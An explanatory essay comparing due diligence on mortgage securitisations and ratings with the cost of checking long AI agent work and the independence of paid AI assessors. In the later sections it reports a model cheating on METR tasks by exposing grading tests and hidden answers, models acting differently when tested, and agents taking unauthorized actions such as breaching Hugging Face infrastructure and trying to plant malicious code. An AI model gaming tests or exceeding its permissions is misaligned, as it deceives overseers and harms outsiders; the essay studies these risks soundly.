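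The EU put duties on the buyer as well. Before a pension fund buys a tranche of an MBS, for example, Article 5 of the Securitisation Regulation requires it to verify that the lender had sound standards for granting the loans. The fund must also check that the seller is keeping at least 5% under Article 6 and providing the information listed in Article 7, which includes the deal documents, regular investor reports and data on each loan, normally every quarter. Article 6 also forbids a seller to secretly pick loans that it expects to do worse than comparable ones it keeps.

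Next, the fund has to assess the loans and the structure, including the waterfall and any events that would change it. After buying, it must monitor late payments and defaults, run regular stress tests and report the results to its managers. It must be able to show its regulator that it understands what it owns, which UBS would have struggled to do in 2007.

The articles require a buyer to do an analysis, but a poor one can still comply. For example, a fund could test a CDO using a small fall in house prices and a correlation of 0.3, and would probably learn nothing from it. Article 8 deals with CDOs more directly by banning most securities made from other securitizations, so European buyers no longer have to work out what a typical mortgage CDO is worth.

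### Lighter duties from 2027

Bank of England staff Evans, Munday and Patil (2026) argue in *Looking at policy holistically* that the post-crisis rules reduced risk but also helped to shrink the market. European governments want it to grow again, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter due diligence and reporting requirements. The Council of the EU (2025) supported simpler checks for repeat transactions whose main risks the buyer already understands. The European Parliament wanted checks to vary with a tranche's seniority and risk.

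Seniority would have been a poor guide to the risk of a mortgage CDO, but it is a much better guide to the risk of a single-layer MBS. The continuing ban on repackaging limits most of the market to one layer.

The EU Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on securitisation rules on 21 October 2026. It brings the firms that certify "simple, transparent and standardised" deals under EU-level supervision, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026). The law firm Walkers thinks the agreement missed a chance to replace detailed due diligence rules with broader principles. Sellers would have to fill in at least 35% fewer mandatory data fields, according to a legal note quoted by Hintze (2026) in *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum*. In early December, market participants were still waiting for the details, and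 the rules seemed likely to take effect in the second quarter of 2027.

The changes to capital rules may matter more than those to paperwork. Walkers' *EU Council And Parliament Strike Deal To Revitalise The EU Securitisation Market* (2026) reports that the minimum risk weight on the safest senior tranches could fall to 5–7%. With a basic capital charge of 8%, a bank could hold $100 million of these tranches with as little as $400,000 to $560,000 of capital. US rules from 2001 required $1.6 million for the same amount of a AAA tranche. The new minimum applies only to deals that meet extra conditions, but banks would again have a strong reason to want a particular label.

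Britain eased its securitisation rules at about the same time. On 25 November 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets, published changes that they expect to save the industry £168 million over a decade. Financial News' *PRA and FCA ease securitisation rules, keep 5% retention* (2026) reports that simpler due diligence starts on 1 January 2027. The rules still ban most repackaging but allow some simple cases. They also let sellers combine a vertical share with a first-loss piece. One respondent objected that this could lower the quality of the risk that sellers keep. The PRA replied that the minimum retention is always 5%, but accepted that the credit risk a seller retains depends on the structure.

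Sellers will no longer have to send their data to a central repository either. Eight respondents supported this, but one argued that repositories let investors and regulators compare deals. The change could therefore mean more work for investors who want to look at the whole market.

### Capital rules without ratings

Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. In 2012 and 2013, American bank regulators replaced them with a formula for securitizations. It starts with a threshold *K*, which depends on the share *w* of loans that are at least 90 days late or in similar trouble. For loans that carry the ordinary 8% capital charge,

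*K* = 0.08(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*.

A bank needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of a tranche that lies entirely below the threshold. It needs less for tranches above the threshold, but at least 1.6% of the tranche's amount.

The AAA tranche in the typical subprime MBS described earlier had a cushion of 19%. While borrowers are paying, its capital charge is only the minimum 1.6%, the same as under the old rules. If 20% of the loans get into serious trouble, *K* rises to 16.4% and the charge on the AAA tranche rises to about 7.4%, even if no agency has downgraded anything.

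The result for CDOs is much harsher. The BBB tranche covers losses between 1% and 4% of the pool, so it lies below the threshold even when every borrower is paying. A bank that owns it needs capital equal to its full value. The formula treats a CDO made from these tranches as a pool whose assets all need 100% capital, so even the super-senior tranche needs 100%. A margin of $400,000 on $100 million, which once gave a bank a 25% return on its capital, would return 0.4%. A bank then has little reason to own such a CDO, whatever its rating.

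American banks must also show that they understand each securitization, or hold capital equal to its full value. The capital formula is still crude because it responds to late payments, so in 2005 it would not have shown a bank that loans were safe only while house prices rose.

### Who chooses the agency

Congress nearly changed how sellers get ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a public board, with investors in the majority, that would assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The seller would still have paid for the rating, but it could not have rewarded a lenient agency with its next deal. Negotiators replaced the plan with a study, which the SEC published in 2012. The SEC never set up the board.

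The SEC requires a seller that hires one agency to give other agencies access to the same information. A rival can then publish an unsolicited rating, which should expose an obvious case of rating shopping. Few agencies have done so, since the work brings in no fee. In the EU, a seller that wants a securitization rated must hire two agencies. A second rating may not help much if each agency adjusts to the other, as Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that Moody's and S&P did before 2008.

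Congress also tried to make agencies liable for ratings quoted in the prospectuses of registered deals. The agencies refused to let sellers quote their ratings, and the market for new registered deals froze in July 2010. SEC staff let sellers leave the ratings out, first for six months and then indefinitely, so the agencies avoided the new liability.

### Ratings policy in 2026

European regulators are now worried about ratings that most investors can't see. In April 2026, ESMA, which supervises rating agencies in the EU, issued its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*. A private rating goes to the person who ordered it, who can share it with up to 150 people, and it can't be used for regulatory purposes. A restricted-subscription rating goes to a selected group with an economic interest in the debt, and investors can use it to meet regulatory requirements.

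ESMA asks whether sellers get restricted ratings from several agencies for the same exposure, and whether this leads to cherry-picking. Secrecy would make cherry-picking easier to hide. If an agency publishes all its ratings, outsiders can at least compare them with later defaults, as researchers did after 2008.

According to the FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), agencies in Britain must review each rating they issue at least once a year, test their methods against past experience and tell the regulator about any errors. The duty to report errors might have forced someone to follow up the experiment that found a correlation of 0.8 between BBB tranches. Testing against past experience would have helped less, because a correlation of 0.3 looked cautious against the available history.

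The agencies also face a new boom, in debt secured on data centers. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* reports that some of this debt has received AAA ratings, including a deal that depends on one redeveloped data center in Illinois. The deal came from TechCore, a vehicle of the investment firm GI Partners. The article compares these ratings with those the agencies gave mortgage securities before 2008.

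Investors can examine one building much more easily than 352,000 mortgages, so the effort of checking is a weak excuse here. But a single building offers no diversification, so the rating has to rest on things like the tenants, the property's value and the size of the cushion. Owners of many such deals could lose money at the same time if demand for computing fell. GlobalCapital points out that commentators have discussed the dangers openly, so the agencies could not claim ignorance as easily as they did after the mortgage crisis.

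### Whether checking became cheaper

Standard loan data reduced some of the work of analyzing a deal. An analyst can load the same fields for every deal instead of rebuilding each seller's records. The new British rules will let sellers use ordinary spreadsheets, according to European DataWarehouse's *EDW Ready to Support the Market's Transition* (2026). But each buyer still has to choose assumptions about house prices and defaults, and then model the waterfall. Extra data fields can even add work if a buyer has to process all of them to satisfy a regulator.

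American insurance regulators went further in 2009, when they stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for residential MBS and paid for a central modelling process instead, as NAIC's *Rating Agencies* explains. PIMCO, which had earlier refused to manage new CDOs, was the first firm to do this modelling. It estimated each security's losses under several paths for the economy and house prices, and the same estimates applied to every insurer that owned the security.

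Using a shared model avoids making hundreds of insurers repeat the same work, and the seller does not choose the modeller. But Becker and Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that the new system sharply reduced the capital insurers needed. One reason was that the capital charge depended on how much of a bond's value in the insurer's accounts could still be lost, so a bond the insurer had already written down needed less capital. A shared model can also spread a mistake to every insurer that relies on it.

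## Buying long AI tasks: where the comparison holds and where it fails

Customers can now give an AI agent, a system that plans its own steps and uses software tools, a job that would take a skilled person days. They then have to decide whether to check the result. The comparison with CDOs depends on the claim that buyers in both markets accept something unchecked when checking costs more than they expect it to save.

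### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent does a 100-hour job, and the customer thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious mistake. The mistake would cost $15,000 if nobody noticed it, but $5,000 to repair if found in time. A check that always finds the mistake saves $10,000 one time in five, so it is worth $2,000. The same reasoning gives the value of investigating a AAA security. At $100 an hour, $2,000 pays for 20 hours of an expert's time, so if a proper check takes 30 hours, the customer is better off skipping it.

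If the seller persuades the customer that the chance of a mistake is 2%, the customer will value the check at only $200, or two hours. An exaggerated claim of reliability, like a mistaken AAA rating, can lead the customer to skip the check that would expose it.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this choice and includes the option of doing the work without AI. Small changes in the ability of the AI or the worker can cause an abrupt switch between doing the work without AI, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking.

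The 100-hour job shows how such a switch could happen. A 15-hour check costs $1,500, so the customer pays for it when the chance of a mistake is 20%. If a better agent reduces the chance to 14%, the check is worth only $1,400 and the customer stops checking. The customer's expected cost falls from $2,500 to $2,100, but the share of jobs with an uncaught mistake rises from zero to 14%.

### Cheaper work and scarce checkers

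Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread through the whole economy. Computing power keeps making AI work cheaper, while checking depends on the time of experienced people. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's pay, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the work to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the decision was good.

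A firm uses AI for a task when that costs less than paying a person, even if the firm can't afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. This zone grows as computing gets cheaper. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so the zone could also grow if AI takes over that routine work and leaves fewer experts later.

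Catalini and colleagues name CDOs before 2008 as an example of "shaky verification", along with the drug thalidomide. The example only partly fits their formula. Waiting for borrowers to default would have revealed the bad mortgages, but Michael Burry saw the danger in public filings about two years before the mass downgrades. Checking is not always expensive when the outcome is far off, if the buyer knows what to look for.

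They contrast this with "easy verification", in which people can test an answer without understanding how the AI found it, as with mathematical proofs. They also point out that most of the first successful AI products produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Longer tasks lose that advantage unless somebody finds an easy way to check them.

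### Agents that people cannot interpret

The economist Markus Brunnermeier helped prove that a bank could hide tampering in its CDOs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a different obstacle, "asymmetric understanding", in which an AI agent may be able to predict what people will do, but people cannot follow how the agent reaches its decisions.

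A firm that delegates work to an employee can sample the work, audit it, ask for reasons and understand what it learns. An AI agent can give reasons too, but they come from the same opaque process as the decision and may not describe what caused it. People who must approve the agent's actions start to do so automatically if there are too many, and they blindly approve actions they cannot understand.

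CDO buyers had too much to work through, but they understood mortgages and payment waterfalls. In this respect, an AI agent could be harder to check than a CDO.

But customers often don't need to know how a product works. Brunnermeier notes that people used aspirin for seven decades before scientists explained its mechanism. He thinks this was reasonable because the drug's effects were stable and it could not adapt to the people testing it. A finished spreadsheet cannot adapt either, so his concern about adaptation seems to apply more to an agent that keeps trading or running a computer system than to one that delivers a single piece of work. He also presents asymmetric understanding as a danger to prepare for, and expects AI's advantages to outweigh its risks.

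### What long tasks have shown so far

The research organization METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The estimates differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

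| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

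A customer who only checked whether the software passed its tests would have counted these attempts as successes. METR had to examine how the model got its results, which takes much more work. The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so ordinary customers might see more or less cheating than METR did.

Agents can also fail at long tasks without cheating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

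The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then drawn broad conclusions from the failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

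The study covers only two papers because checking them took experts days. Each agent used about $1,000 to $1,250 of its model budget, not counting the computers for its experiments. If a careful review took two eight-hour days of an expert's time at $100 an hour, it would cost $1,600, which is more than the AI model cost for the research.

The study has limits besides its size. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But a second test of one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

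In October 2026, OpenAI released far more AI research than anyone could check quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

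OpenAI had translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the majority that no computer has checked.

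If the 42% applies evenly, about 216 of the 372 problems have no machine-checked proof. The model would have spent about 650 hours on them. If a mathematician needed a 40-hour week to check each one, checking them all would take about 8,600 hours. The one-week figure is a guess, and some papers may take much longer. According to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

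These cases show that checking long AI work can be expensive and is often necessary, but they do not show how often paying customers skip it. Research on human reviewers does not settle this either, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that do long tasks.

### How the budget grows with the work

Hardie and MacKenzie's return-per-loan figures allow a numerical comparison of the two markets, though they do not make it themselves. From the MBS to the CDO-squared, the margin rose 5.4-fold and the number of mortgages 4,349-fold, so the budget for checking grew as roughly the 0.2 power of the work. At that rate, ten times as much work brings only 1.6 times as much money to check it. However, three securities are too few to establish a rule, and sampling would have reduced the work.

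An AI task's value is likely to grow much faster with its length. A job that replaces 100 hours of a person's time saves about ten times as much as one that replaces ten hours, so the budget for checking can grow in proportion to the work. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the cost of checking grows.

The table compares two invented cases. In both, a person costs $100 an hour, and the AI costs $10 for each hour of human work it replaces. In the first case, the agent rebuilds a software library that already has good automated tests, and a person spends three minutes reading code for each hour of work replaced. In the second, the agent writes a research report whose parts all depend on one another, so a person has to check every part against every other part. Checking time therefore grows with the square of the job's length, starting from two hours for a ten-hour job.

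| Work replaced | Saving before any check | Cost of checking the software | Cost of checking the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $900 | $50 | $200 |
| 40 hours | $3,600 | $200 | $3,200 |
| 100 hours | $9,000 | $500 | $20,000 |
| 400 hours | $36,000 | $2,000 | $320,000 |

Checking the software always costs about 6% of the saving, but checking the report costs more than the AI saves once the job passes 45 hours. A customer wouldn't pay $20,000 to check a report that a person could write for $10,000, so they would have to hire the person, check only part of the report or trust it unchecked.

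*SWE-Marathon* (2026) suggests that the first case is realistic for some software. It gives agents 20 tasks that would each take experts 40 to 400 hours, and automated tests check the results. For some products with a user interface, a second AI agent also tries out the product, and the lower of the two scores counts. But these tests were written in advance, and a customer with a new problem may have to pay somebody to write them.

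There is less evidence on how human supervision grows with task length. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent carried out a ten-week research project, and a person supervised it for about one to two hours a day during the active phases. At a steady daily rate, total supervision time grows in proportion to the length of the active work. But the person was mainly looking for runs that had stalled or were going wrong, so this figure leaves out the time needed to judge the research.

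Even when checking costs little, failed attempts can make an agent more expensive than a person. Suppose the chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by one time horizon, and the customer pays for and checks every attempt until one succeeds. With METR's time-horizon estimate of 11.3 hours, the agent in the software example costs less than a person only for jobs of up to about 31 hours. With the estimate of 71 hours, the limit is about 194 hours. With the estimate of 270 hours, it is above 700 hours, but a customer should ignore that estimate because it counts cheating as success.

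### What makes AI work easier to check

A customer can order the same job several times and compare the results, which a CDO buyer could not do. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking reports, spreadsheets and code changes, starts from ten attempts at each task and tests individual claims against evidence.

Repeated attempts help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of two attempts has a 20% chance of failing, both fail 4% of the time when the failures are independent, and 12% of the time when their correlation is 0.5, by the formula used earlier for two loans. Attempts by one model probably share some causes of failure, as the mortgages behind a CDO did.

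Another advantage is that a customer can test an agent on jobs with known answers before trusting it with a real one. If the agent completes 30 trials without a mistake, its failure rate on similar jobs is probably below 10%, since an agent that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time. This works well for short jobs. But if a 100-hour job takes ten hours to check, 30 trials would take 300 hours of an expert's time, and the customer might have to repeat them when the seller updates the model.

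Customers can also ask for work in stages that they can test separately. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades long computer tasks this way, giving credit for each intermediate goal that an automated check can confirm. Sometimes only a few steps matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Someone approving every outside change would have reviewed two actions instead of 98.

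Testing each stage cannot show whether the whole project was a good idea. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied completed every engineering step, but their research was still poor.

#### AI help with checking

AI can do some of the checking. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its model had taken about 88 hours to produce a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said that translating the solution into a formal proof and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long. Mint notes that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a proof that a computer has accepted.

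For ordinary programming, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having a model check each of its own steps raised the total cost to 3.0–3.9 times that of an unchecked run. Using a smaller, separate checker reduced this to 2.1–2.3 times. If an unchecked run costs $20, the most expensive checked run costs $78, which is less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time in the earlier examples.

AI checkers can find real mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes in all five were real. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

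The same uncertainty affects a larger comparison in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). AI found a serious error in a central claim in 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September. Many mathematicians now check their drafts with AI before posting them, which could explain the fall. But these checks remove only the errors that AI can find, so we can't tell from these figures whether the errors it misses have become rarer.

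Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. More output would then pass inspection while its quality got worse. The agents in the Kirgis study also made poor use of the AI reviews they received. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but a more lenient outside tool did for some early drafts. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports. Banks shopping for ratings chose among opinions in a similar way, though nothing suggests the agents meant to mislead anyone.

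#### No resale chain

Most customers use the AI work they buy, so unlike Citigroup's CDO traders, they suffer from its mistakes and have a reason to remember them. This should make AI buyers more careful, but that is an inference from how the two markets work, which no study cited here has tested.

The difference could also shrink. A consultant can sell an agent's report to a client, and programmers can build new software on unchecked code. Mistakes can then spread through layers of work. In a small example, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of OpenAI's mathematics papers and affected two related ones, so OpenAI withdrew all three.

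### What makes unchecked AI work more dangerous

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so good trial results may not predict how they behave in real work. A mortgage could not change its behavior when someone examined it, although lenders could lie about it.

One model can also serve very many customers. If 1,000 customers each face an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, about ten will suffer one. If the 1% risk comes instead from a hidden flaw that would affect them all, there is a 99% chance that nobody has a problem and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Each customer faces the same risk in both cases and has the same reason to check, but the second case is far more dangerous for the economy.

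It is unclear how often customers of one model would fail together. Brunnermeier notes that much AI trading relies on similar models, which could make coordination easier. But he cites experiments by Anand and colleagues in which language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways, while simpler trading algorithms coordinated more.

Shared failures would also weaken any guarantee from the seller. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when customers can't easily check work, a provider who takes responsibility for it is not interchangeable with one who doesn't. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by insuring their results. Such insurance could work well for scattered mistakes, but if many claims arrived together, an AI company could run out of money, as AIG did.

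#### Harm to other people

An agent's mistake may also harm people other than the customer. Brunnermeier describes two cases from 2026 in which agents being tested affected outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a test. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. In both cases the testers had turned off or weakened some of the usual safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen with ordinary customers.

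A customer's decision not to check can be reasonable for the customer and bad for everyone else. In the 100-hour job, the customer saved $400 by moving to a better agent and dropping the check. If the uncaught mistakes had harmed outsiders, the customer would have had no financial reason to count that harm unless the law required the customer to pay for it. Taxpayers were in a similar position to those outsiders in 2008, when they had to rescue banks that had saved money by not studying their CDOs.

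Requiring everyone to check more might not solve this. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing power to unauthorized goals, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits all firms together, and no firm accounts for its own effect on that risk.

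In Pinter's model, checking reduces an agent's incentive to divert computing power. But when all firms check more, more AI capacity goes into useful work, firms compete harder for employees, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which restores some of the incentive to divert. Pinter therefore finds that spending more on checks does not always leave people better off, but that moving a little money from AI capacity to checking can.

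## Assessors paid by AI companies and the lesson of the rating agencies

A customer who can't check an AI system could rely on an expert who has already examined it, as CDO buyers relied on the rating agencies. A few small organizations examine the most advanced ("frontier") models. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the whole field has only a few hundred full-time staff.

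These assessors depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies for funding. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives its assessors money or subsidized computing and says this compensation never depends on the results.

AI companies generally decide which assessors get access and how much they see. In January 2026, most outside assessors could only send a model questions and study its answers, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. METR saw more, including the model's unedited reasoning, when it produced its three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

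### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would fund these evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

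Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives an assessor unusual freedom. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its findings without permission, though Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks a cut was unjustified.

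Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against other significant business ties of this kind, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

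OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce, a nonprofit, has about six weeks. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

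In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that working closely with independent safety organizations remained a core part of its safety work.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The company accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Even with that authority, regulators learned only in late 2007 that Citigroup had been leaving its AAA CDOs out of a capital calculation.

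### The issuer-pays argument

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that AI companies are repeating the rating agencies' issuer-pays arrangement. A company that chooses and pays its assessor can go elsewhere after a harsh report, so an assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The paper cites how banks shopped for ratings before 2008. An AI assessor could relax its standards to keep a customer even if no company ever switched.

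Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument and add that paying the same fee whatever the result isn't enough, because the assessor may still expect to lose future work if it writes an unfavorable report. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting to it, so losing Enron would have cost Andersen more than twice the audit fee. This is a reason to worry about Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

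For a nonprofit like METR, losing access could do as much harm as losing a fee. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) nevertheless found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill can therefore still criticize it publicly, but outsiders can't tell how much more the assessor would have published without that dependence.

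Many of the people proposing reform also stand to gain from it. Both papers have authors who work for evaluation organizations, which would benefit from rules requiring more evaluation.

### Taking the choice away from the company

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for assessments but not choose their assessors. A law would require the companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, with higher fees for more complicated assessments. Drug companies in the United States have paid for government reviews of their products in a similar way since 1992.

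A fund administrator independent of both sides would then invite bids from independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that assess AI systems against stated requirements. Each IVO would submit a plan describing what it would test, how, and what evidence it needed. The administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object to an IVO with a conflict of interest or too little expertise, but it could not choose a replacement.

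The administrator would pay the IVO for completing each stage of the plan, regardless of the findings, which the administrator would not need to see. This goes further than the proposal for assigning rating agencies that Congress dropped in 2010, under which each seller would still have paid for its own rating.

An oversight body would review a random sample of assessments, plus any that were high-stakes or drew credible complaints. If an IVO's conclusions lacked support, it would have to redo the work at its own expense, and it could lose its licence after repeated failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. In its inspections, that board has repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking and inattention to detail, so this kind of review can expose poor work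 without ending it.

A common fund would do little for an assessor whose main worry is losing access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitrator whose decisions about access would bind both sides. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Organizations like METR may benefit more from these measures than from the fund.

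#### Payment by insurers or customers

Brundage and colleagues discuss others who could pay assessors, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate assessment. But AIG had the same incentive when it guaranteed CDOs, and it still underestimated their risk. An insurer also has little financial interest in harm that its policies don't cover.

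Customers should want strict assessments too, but each would be tempted to let the others pay for them. Skreta and Veldkamp found a similar problem with ratings bought by investors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one method because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they want progress on the question by the end of 2026.

### What the new laws require

American states have begun to legislate on AI assessors. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the laws as they stood in October 2026.

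| Law | Enacted | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Would-be IVOs must get a state designation by 2028, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | The state can select up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot |

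Only the Illinois law requires companies to undergo an audit. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name an authority to approve auditors. A strict reading of "financially independent" would rule out an auditor that takes fees from the company it audits. A looser reading might rule out only investments in the company, leaving the issuer-pays problem in place.

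California's two laws should make it easier to find a qualified assessor, but they don't create demand for one. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, among others, had not signed by January 2026.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). A separate draft bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because a small nonprofit could hardly afford to be sued by an AI company over an honest report. But Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

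### Few clients, no default record and no capital rule

The rating agencies depended on a small number of banks, and AI assessors have even fewer potential clients. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. An assessor that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get 17% from each, over both limits.

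Having few clients also helps AI assessors, who can spend weeks on one model, whereas the rating agencies were short of time for each deal. A company that drops METR also can't easily find an equally reputable replacement. Brundage and colleagues want a much larger pool of auditors, which would add expertise and capacity. But as long as companies choose their own auditors, it would also give them more chances to find a lenient one.

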